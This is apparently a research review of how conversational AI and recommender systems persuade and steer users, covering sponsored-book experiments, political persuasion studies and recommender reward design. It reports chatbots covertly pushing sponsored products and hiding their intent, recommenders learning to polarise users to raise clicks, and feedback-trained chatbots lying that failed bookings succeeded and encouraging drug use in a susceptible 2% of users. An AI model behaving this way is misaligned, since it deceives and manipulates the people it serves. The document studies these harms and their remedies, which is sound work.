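The software picked sponsored books at random, so they were on average no better or worse than the rest. An assistant that argued for whichever book suited the reader would have led people to a sponsored one about 20% of the time, so any excess measures steering. With the persuasive chatbot, the excess was 41 percentage points, meaning that about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book took a sponsored one.

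In the paper's main comparison, persuasion nearly tripled the rate seen with search, from 22.4% to 61.2%. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that only placed sponsored books first added 4.4 of those 38.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from −3.9 to 12.7 points, so a chat window alone may add something. The other 34.4 points, or 89% of the total, came from telling the chatbot to persuade, an instruction that the operator chose to give. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they carried out that instruction.

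The search page was also a weak comparison. Its rate of 22.4% could easily be due to chance, so paid placement hardly worked there. A real advertiser would pay to appear in searches that suit its product and write its own sales copy.

### Labels, warnings and concealment

The label and warning together lowered the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. This 5.7-point fall was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The result is weak evidence that labels have no effect, but much better evidence that they do not bring the share back to anywhere near 20%. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, so differences between the two batches of participants could have affected these comparisons slightly.

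To measure detection, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. It was 17.9% for the persuasive chatbot, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% with concealment. Scores were low mostly because people noticed nothing. Among those who noticed something about the persuasive chatbot, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

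The 35.1% score for the labelled version is surprisingly low, since everyone in that group had received a warning. Some people may have seen the labels but said they noticed no bias because they did not think of open advertising as bias. The researchers similarly suggest that people registered the label without applying it to what the chatbot told them. In either case, the score probably understates how many people knew that some books were sponsored.

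When the AI concealed its persuasion, the share of people who noticed any bias fell to 14.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the 11% to 12% in the two versions without persuasion. Concealment also reduced sales of sponsored books by 20.5 points compared with open persuasion, though they were still about twice what chance would produce.

### How the chatbots sold the books

The researchers sorted the chatbots' sales techniques into 11 types, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three LLMs labelled every book description in the persuasive conversations, and a technique counted only if all three found it.

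When simply told to persuade, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often, and praised their reception or cultural importance without support in the catalogue 43 points more often. Plainly false claims, such as an invented award, were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

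The chatbots also presented unsponsored books less favorably. They added caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often, and gave flat descriptions with no reason to read them 42 points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

Caveats and flat descriptions were most strongly associated with a sponsored choice, followed by personalisation. Readers were 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than when it treated both alike. Superlatives showed no clear association, probably because nearly every sponsored description had them. These results are only correlations, because the chatbots adapted their techniques to each reader, and readers who were easy to persuade may have drawn out more of them.

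If the association is causal, it helps explain why the "Sponsored" label had so little effect. A shopper who sees the label on one pair of secateurs can discount the praise for that pair, but cannot tell from it that the assistant was lukewarm about the other four because of the sponsorship. The label did not restrain the chatbots either, and some presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

When told to hide their intent, the chatbots personalised less and nearly stopped describing unsponsored books in flat terms. Differences in technique and wording statistically account for over 90% of the gap between open and concealed persuasion. Much of what makes this kind of selling effective also seems to make it easier to notice.

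### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure would have readily taken the cash.

The test supports a narrower conclusion because it compares the chosen book only with a dollar, and readers could not ask for a different book. Someone steered from an excellent match to a fairly good one might keep the second book and still be worse off. The sponsored books also came from lists of favourites and matched what the reader had asked for, so a shop with a worse product to sell might get a different result. Readers' confidence that the book was a good fit did not differ between versions, so persuasion gave them no detectable benefit.

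The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, explained the purpose of the experiment and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with search. In the group with open persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book (17%) now took the dollar, compared with about 8% in the search group.

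Most people who had kept the book therefore still wanted it once they knew about the sponsorship. But they were a minority, since most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Sticking with a choice is also easier than admitting a mistake, especially minutes later. The drop was as large among people who had seen labels all along, so learning about sponsorship cannot be the whole cause. Reading that the experiment was about manipulation may have put some people off.

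Participants had little to lose from a poor choice, at most a free eBook that most of them valued at less than a dollar. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed an obvious defence. People buying a laptop with their own money would probably check more. But a real sponsor could aim its product at people likely to want it, and people may trust an assistant they have used for months more than one they started using ten minutes ago.

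### The 2024 experiment

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test with a simpler choice. People discussed two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then said which they would buy. The researchers told the assistant to find out what people wanted and subtly push them towards one of the products without lying, and they varied which product it favoured.

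They estimate that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other way. This figure measures the difference between two opposite pushes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 34.4 points in the bookshop. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18% of people away from what they would have chosen with a neutral assistant. The bookshop effect was roughly twice as large. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the bookshop also had five options instead of two, which left more people to convert.

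Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants noticed the steering, far more than the 22% who noticed bias in the bookshop. This may be because one-sided advice is easier to spot when there are only two products. The effect was weaker among people who noticed, but still significant. Nobody in this experiment bought or received anything, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour than the bookshop experiment.

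### Purchases at a working retailer

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed randomised experiments run between September 2023 and June 2024 at a large cross-border online retailer, where customers spend their own money and can return what they buy. One covered 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. Two-thirds got a chatbot that could answer in any language. The rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available, which had been the company's normal practice.

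The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, from about $1.68 to $1.95 per customer. Nearly all of the gain came from more people buying. The share who bought something rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while the amount each buyer spent did not change significantly. There is no sign that the chatbot persuaded people to buy more expensive products, which would have raised spending per buyer.

No service is an easy baseline to beat, and an unhelpful automatic message may itself have driven customers away. In further comparisons, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Customers served by the chatbot with a human as backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, although the evidence for that difference is weak.

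Fang and colleagues also checked whether customers regretted their purchases. The chatbot did not significantly change the return rate over the following year, and the share of good reviews rose by 4.5%, a borderline result. Model-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1% and lowered returns by 3.9%. Model-written marketing messages lowered returns by 11.4% but had no significant effect on sales. If the systems had tricked people into buying things they did not want, returns would probably have risen. However, returning a cheap item across a border is inconvenient, so return rates miss some dissatisfied customers.

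These results are consistent with an assistant that mostly answers questions people needed answered, but they don't prove it. The company did not release the conversations, and the researchers say they cannot separate information from persuasion. (One of them worked for the retailer, and two others were its consultants.) New and infrequent customers gained most from the AI tools, which could be because they know less about the shop or because they may be easier to influence. The bookshop experiment showed that instructing an assistant to favour a sponsor is effective, and the retailer's experiments showed that an assistant can sell more without visible regret among customers, but neither tested sponsored advice in a working shop.

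### Changing political opinions

Much larger experiments have tested whether conversation with AI changes people's beliefs, mostly about politics. They are relevant to recommenders because they isolate features that shopping assistants also have, such as conversation and tailoring to the user.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports on 76,977 people in Britain who each talked to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Persuasive conversations raised the average rating by 9.4 points compared with a control group, which does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

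Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. This supports the premise that a system that can hold a conversation influences people more than one that only displays text.

Training also affected how persuasive a model was. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and probably similar in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. A company could therefore get a persuasive model without using the largest one, but it would need records of which conversations had worked. A shop that logs its sales has something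 similar.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, describes experiments in three countries in which three-round conversations shifted voters' preferences and policy views. Part of the effect lasted more than a month.

### AI against human persuaders

A large effect means more if a person could not have produced it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. These people included competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had voted on which issues to argue, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

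AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for the debaters. None of the 275 people in the main comparison clearly did better than the AI average. An earlier experiment by Salvi and others, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, had suggested that GPT-4 could match or beat ordinary people in online debates. The newer result extends this to experts.

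The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI system that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance. The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, as the debaters did.

Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message, replied almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. Participants also found the slower AI less enjoyable to talk to, but their ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned.

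Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In their two American experiments, with over 10,000 participants, a Claude chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a person making the case, and no better than a real campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds. Several differences could explain this. The human competitors were on film rather than typing, and the researchers had picked one of the videos because it had done well before. Their models were also older. But the amount of text may matter most. Their prompt asked for simple language, careful listening and rapport, and in the first experiment the chatbot typically wrote 258 words in an entire conversation, fewer than the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single message.

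In the same experiments, half of the chatbots said they were AI and half claimed to be human, but this made no difference to how far opinions moved. Knowing that a chatbot is AI seems to protect people as little as knowing that a book is sponsored.

### Whether the claims were true

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to argue from facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimate that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate.

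The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the later comparison with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An assistant might therefore be able to stay honest and lose little persuasiveness.

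In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked just as strongly as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. A shopper who feels well informed about steel grades and spring tension after a conversation therefore cannot take that feeling as evidence that the details were right.

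### What personalised messages add

Researchers expected personalisation to be one of AI's main advantages in persuasion. Chen and colleagues cite work by Matz and others (2024) as one reason to expect chatbots to be more persuasive when they tailor their arguments to the individual. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes another experiment, in which people judged political adverts matched to their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones. However, Chen and colleagues point out that messages people rate as more persuasive are often no better at changing minds.

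Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion directly and found that personalisation added little to persuasion. They tried three methods. One put the person's initial rating and their reasons for it into the prompt. The other two trained models on such information together with nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and political party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

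The models without personal data could still respond to what people typed, so the 0.43 points measure what a stored profile adds to an ordinary conversation, not the full effect of tailoring. If a voter has explained her worries about rent, knowing her age and party may add nothing useful.

Personal data could also matter more in shopping than in politics, because much the same evidence about a tax can persuade most people, while readers differ in which novels they enjoy. In the bookshop experiment, linking a book to the reader's tastes was the only way of praising it that predicted a sponsored choice, with an association of 11.8 points. The chatbot's information about those tastes came from the conversation, and the researchers did not vary how much of it the chatbot had. A shop with ten years of purchase records might gain more from personal data than the political experiments suggest,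 but the results so far neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### From opinions to acts

A participant gives up nothing by moving a slider from 40 to 50. They can do so out of politeness, or because the arguments are fresh, and then vote as they would have before. An act such as giving money or signing a public document does require a sacrifice, so it is better evidence that the conversation had a practical effect.

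*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, in which AI tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on donations were smaller. In a task where people could click up to 100 times to raise money, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and this increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

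The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few cases. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points, which left little variation in signing to correlate with opinion change. The results are good evidence that a ranking of chatbots by their effect on opinion may not predict their effect on behaviour, but weaker evidence that the two effects are unrelated.

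Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. The AI could therefore get people to act without changing their beliefs. Similarly, it may be easier for a shopping assistant to get someone who already wants secateurs to order them today than to convince someone else that they need a pair.

Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with human experts included a donation test. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. As with the free eBooks, the stakes were small and the researchers had just provided the money. Neither a £1 gift nor a signature shows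 what people would do with a larger sum of their own, such as a month's rent.

### How long the effects last

The effect of a conversation fades at a rate that varies between experiments. People in the 2025 British study retained 36% to 42% of their initial change of opinion one month after talking to GPT-4o. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 57% of the change remained after five weeks.

In the longest follow-up, five to ten months after the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave people from the charity experiment another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated.

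The remaining 1.9 points suggest that people had not just been telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for ten months, but the lasting effect of one conversation is small. This fading matters less for purchases, because the buyer has already bought the product when the effect wears off and can only undo the sale by returning it. People talk to assistants repeatedly, and none of these studies tested whether regular conversations would renew the effect or add to it.

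### Paid attention

Nearly everyone in the political experiments was paid to take part. Chen and colleagues point out that a real campaign has to win a person's attention before it can change their mind, and that most research measures only the second step. If a conversation raises support for a policy by 13 percentage points among those who have it, but only 1 in 100 people invited accept, support among everyone invited rises by 0.13 points.

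Persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost an estimated $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign would find it much harder to recruit millions of people willing to discuss immigration with a chatbot than to buy more television adverts. Some people might be willing, since the British participants in 2025 had to send only two messages to earn their fee, yet their conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. However, they had already signed up for a paid survey.

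Attention is less of an obstacle for a shopping assistant, because customers come to it with a question. Everyone in the retailer's chatbot experiment did so without being paid, so its estimated effect on sales does not need to be lowered to account for paid attention. The bookshop estimate should still be lowered somewhat, because participants had agreed to choose a book before they left, whereas a shopper who dislikes the assistant's advice can close the window or look at another shop.

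## Whether recommenders learn to change their users

The bookshop chatbots steered readers because they were instructed to, but training could produce similar behaviour without such instructions. Many recommenders learn from a reward, a number that developers compute from clicks, purchases, viewing time or approval. In reinforcement learning, the system tries recommendations and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a high reward. If influencing users raises the reward, training can make the system more likely to influence them.

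### Reward misspecification

A reward is misspecified if it can rise without the result its designers wanted. A shop that rewards its assistant for sales gives equal credit for secateurs that a customer uses for ten years and a pair that stays in a drawer. *Recommender Ecosystems*, by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, makes a similar point about a camera, whose value depends on how well it serves the buyer over time, which the system may never observe.

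A system can exploit a misspecified reward, which researchers call reward hacking, without influencing anybody. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a language model to write short profiles of users. One version of the reward was the probability that a prediction model assigned to the right answer when given the profile. The profiles then focused on the user's recent activity and left out most of the information from other sources, because activity raised that probability the most.

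### A two-step example

Suppose a video app makes one recommendation now and one later, and its reward is the number of minutes watched. If it recommends what the user already likes, the user watches 5 minutes each time. If it recommends a habit-forming category, the user watches only 3 minutes now but 9 later, once the habit has formed.

| Choice | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve current tastes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
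| Push the habit-forming category | 3 | 9 | 12 |

A system that learns only from the immediate reward serves current tastes, which yields 5 rather than 3, while a system that learns from the total reward pushes the category, which yields 12 rather than 10. Nobody chose that aim. The system needs no concept of a habit to do this, only enough experience of both options to learn which yields more in total.

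Systems that learn over several steps usually give later rewards slightly less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. Pushing then yields more reward than serving if 3 + 9γ is more than 5 + 5γ, which is true when γ is above 0.5. With a factor of 0.95, for example, pushing yields 11.55 and serving yields 9.75. With a factor of 0, the system would ignore later rewards and serve current tastes.

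The same numbers could result from a good change. If the category were gardening and the user came to love it, the 9 minutes would reflect real enjoyment.

### Polarising users first and pleasing them later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named this problem "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They describe two ways a recommendation can lead to a reward. In the first, the user likes the item and clicks on it, as the designers intended. In the second, the item changes the user's interests in a way that makes later clicks more likely. Kasirzadeh later co-wrote the 2024 monograph, which lists reward misspecification among the risks to society.

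A recommender has data on users' clicks but not on the interests behind them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A system that learns over several steps can still affect such hidden interests, because they influence the clicks it records later.

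By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change anyone's interests. The push in the two-step example meets this test because, without the habit, the category would earn 3 both times and the system would serve current tastes.

They then tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to do this. Each simulated user received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. There were five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. The researchers also built in a polarising effect, so that a post from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates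 the long-run reward of each option in each situation.

The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify left-wing users. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly showed centrists what they already liked. Repeating the training produced the same strategy, which also appeared with types of user not included in it.

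The researchers built in the effect that the algorithm exploited, so the experiment shows only that an ordinary algorithm can find such an effect if it exists. The gain was also small. A crude alternative that picked sources at random for the first ten posts, then stayed with whichever had done best, earned about as much. A company could therefore have avoided deliberate polarisation with little loss of reward, but it could not have learned from the reward alone that there was anything to avoid.

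### Predicting and penalising shifts in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a company could predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The model inferred what users wanted at each point and predicted how their preferences would change under a different recommender.

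They also needed a standard for acceptable change, and chose two reference points: the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which they call natural shifts. A recommender does well on these measures if users with the reference tastes would also have liked the items they choose under its influence.

| Recommender | Appeal to current tastes (engagement) | Appeal to initial tastes | Appeal to tastes after random recommendations |
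|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement by recommending items that, on balance, would not have appealed to the same users at the start. The one-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction but less, so looking only one step ahead reduces the problem but does not remove it.

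The penalty kept users close to both reference points, which is partly to be expected because training rewarded the system for exactly these two measures. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system and 8% lower than with the one-step system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

A real company would have to rely on predicted users, and the predictions were too optimistic. When the researchers trained and scored an unpenalised system on predicted users, the three measures totalled 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The predictions still ranked the systems correctly, so they could help a company choose between two recommenders even if they understated the harm.

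### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can be trained using a thumbs-up from the user as its reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave better ratings to replies that encouraged it. In another, a flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users gave worse ratings if the chatbot admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

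The researchers then changed the drug-use setting and others like it so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In most runs the background information included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

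Tests that average over all users can miss this. On standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the model trained on a user population that was 2% susceptible scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, so the scores could give a developer false confidence. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

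These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot did not have to plan ahead. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm, possibly because training became unstable. In most of the settings, the chatbot exploited a weakness users already had and did not change what they wanted. The closest case to user tampering involved people undecided about something such as trying a cigarette. The chatbot left out the drawbacks, and those who went ahead gave its later messages better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

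Williams and colleagues cite a related study with real people (Wen and others, 2024), in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower because those raters were evaluating answers, not asking for advice about their own lives.

### What companies reward

Kuaishou's OneRec, which generates semantic IDs for videos, handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps by mid-2025. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec's main reward is a learned score that combines predictions of several reactions, including clicks, long views and likes. For a small sample of users, the system generates 512 videos, a separate model scores each one, and training makes the system more likely to generate the higher-scoring videos.

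Each video gets its own score, which does not rise if the video makes later ones more successful. This weakens the case that OneRec learns to tamper with users. However, Kuaishou judges new versions of the system by the time people spend in the app and by a measure of their activity over seven days. If engineers keep whichever version does best, they could select a habit-forming one even though training does not reward a video's effect on later ones.

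The OneRec team calls its reward design "very rudimentary". In one experiment, the only reward was the predicted chance of viewing. A change in the training method raised that prediction by 5.6%, but the gain in app time over the old recommender barely moved, from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team attributes the gap to "slight reward hacking". In another test with the same reward, reinforcement learning raised the gain in watch time from 1.6% to 3.2%, but the drop in the number of videos viewed also grew, from 4.2% to 9.9%. People may have been happy to spend more time on fewer videos, but neither figure measures that.

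The next version, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), used real viewing instead of predictions. Its reward compares how long someone played a video with that person's own record for videos of similar length. Roughly the top quarter of results count as successes, videos the user disliked count as failures, and training ignores the rest. A useful side effect of this comparison is that a higher level of viewing earns nothing extra once it has become normal for that person.

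The report presents real feedback as a way to avoid reward hacking. Real feedback removes the errors of a model that predicts people's reactions, but watching something still isn't the same as being glad to have watched it. The choice of reward also changed what people did in the app. The learned score and the viewing-time reward increased time spent by similar amounts, 0.27% and 0.30%, but the learned score raised comments by 15.5%, compared with 0.9% for the viewing-time reward.

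In online shopping, the rewards are closer to sales. *OneMall* (2026), also from Kuaishou, takes its reward from the live ranking model's predictions of clicks and purchases. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a shopping recommender trained with a "business score", which a formula computes from users' behaviour, and a learned reward model.

Some platforms do reward recommendations for their longer-term effects. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Pinterest has added to its ranking models for the home feed, search and notifications. The method credits a recommendation for what the user does later in the session, such as saving or downloading other pictures, and penalises pictures that people open and abandon within a second. In live tests, engagement rose and people came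 back more often.

To choose these rewards, the Pinterest team looked for behaviour that preceded a change of habit. Among people who had used the site on at most one day in each of two weeks, 4% used it on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving pictures and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change, while skimming many categories did not. People also returned sooner after longer sessions. These correlations could mean that people found the site more useful or that they found it harder to leave.

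According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), Spotify's engineers based a long-term model on the hypothesis that recommendations increase satisfaction by helping listeners form habits of returning to particular items. That may well be true of a favourite podcast, but it may not be true of every product that a recommender can make habitual.

Chatbot developers also train their models on user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI as evidence that this can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *WildReward* (2026) extracts ratings from ordinary conversations by classifying each user's next message. An enthusiastic follow-up such as "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" scores four out of five, and only explicit satisfaction scores five. The classifier checks the quality of the answer itself only when the message is unclear, so bad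 advice can still score highly if the user is clearly pleased with it.

### Telling a harmful shift from learning

The main objection to the research on tampering is that its users were simulated. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their users, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the system could gain from changing users' tastes, and Williams and colleagues told the simulated users which replies to prefer. Carroll and colleagues said in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice. The company papers report time, clicks and sales, so they don't measure this either.

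There is evidence that recommendations can change what real people say they like. Adomavicius and others (2013), whom Carroll and colleagues cite, studied anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen. People who saw a system's predicted rating for an item moved their own ratings towards it. This supports one step in the argument that recommenders learn to tamper with users' preferences, but a changed rating for one item does not show a lasting change in taste, and no system in that research had learned to exploit the effect.

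Clicks on a live platform are hard to interpret because the user and the system change together. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), based on a field experiment, explains how a temporary campaign can alter a feed after the campaign ends, because the recommender has learned from people's responses. If someone watches more gardening videos a month later, they may have developed an interest in gardening, or the system may have detected one they already had.

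Even a real change in taste may be welcome. Boutilier and colleagues point out that people often don't have fully formed preferences, especially about items they don't know, and work them out partly under the recommender's influence. Someone who has never pruned a rose, for example, has no view on secateurs for a system to respect or violate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the worrying version of this process "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards whatever suits its operator and then satisfies the wishes it has created.

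Click data contains little of what separates the two cases, which is whether the person would endorse the change on reflection and whether they could have seen the alternatives. The obvious way to find out is to ask users, but people whose tastes have changed will tend to judge the change by their new tastes.

### Remedies and their costs

A company could remove the incentive in the two-step example by training its recommender to look only one step ahead, but this would also rule out planning that benefits users. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with eight users and two creators, each of whom needs at least four users to stay on the platform. Five users prefer the first creator and three prefer the second. If the system gives everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves and three users permanently lose the creator they preferred. Sending the second creator one user who was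 nearly indifferent between the two would have kept both on the platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which the parts of the system that represent other interests, such as those of creators, plan ahead, but the part that represents the user does not.

Another option is to reward the system for matching a separate model of the user's tastes instead of the user's actual clicks. The system then gets no reward for changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests. The approach suits a single shopping conversation better than a feed that runs for years. *SimRec* (2026) trains a shopping-style assistant over whole conversations with a simulated user, and rewards it for finding an item from a set fixed in advance and for keeping the conversation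 short. This gives the assistant no reason to change what the user wants, but real shoppers do not start with a fixed set of acceptable items.

A developer could limit preference change instead of forbidding it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for how far a system may move someone's preferences over a given period, and a maximum for any single step. Both limits depend on a baseline recommender, which represents how the person would have developed otherwise. According to the paper, the right baseline varies with culture and a person's stage of development. Carroll and colleagues' random recommender is easy to define but is an odd model of natural development, since hardly anyone chooses what to watch at random. A cap would also slow an enthusiastic beginner's growing interest in gardening, unless the system could recognise that this change was welcome.

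Correcting the reward for one known problem is simpler. OneRec increased the exposure of low-quality viral videos, many of them clipped from other people's work. The team reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share exceeded a target. Their exposure fell by 9.6%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable. This worked because Kuaishou could already identify the videos. The method would not help with a harm that nobody has noticed, such as bad advice that only 2% of users receive.

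Users can also protect themselves. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who engage less with recommended content when it pulls their opinions away from where they started. In the long run, the recommendations stop affecting their opinions directly, but these users also consume less content, including some they would have enjoyed. The model assumes that users notice the drift, and the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment would have been the least likely to notice it.

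## How large the harms are and how they can be measured

The bookshop experiment measured how often a persuasive chatbot changed people's choices. The total harm also depends on how many people use such a chatbot and what each changed choice costs them. One way to estimate it is to multiply five factors:

harm = people exposed × share of recommendations affected × change in choice × loss per changed choice × persistence

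Persistence is how often the loss recurs. A one-off purchase counts once, while an unwanted subscription counts every month until the user cancels it. The same formula applies to fake shops, where the change in choice is the share of people who follow the link and pay. Podqi's test of scam links measured only the second factor.

| Factor | Best current figure for steering |
|---|---|
| People exposed | Roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 sought advice on products or services |
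| Share of recommendations affected | None (figures exist for adverts shown near answers, which is a different quantity) |
| Change in choice | 34 percentage points, from one experiment with free books |
| Loss per changed choice | None |
| Persistence | None for purchases |

### How many people ask for product advice

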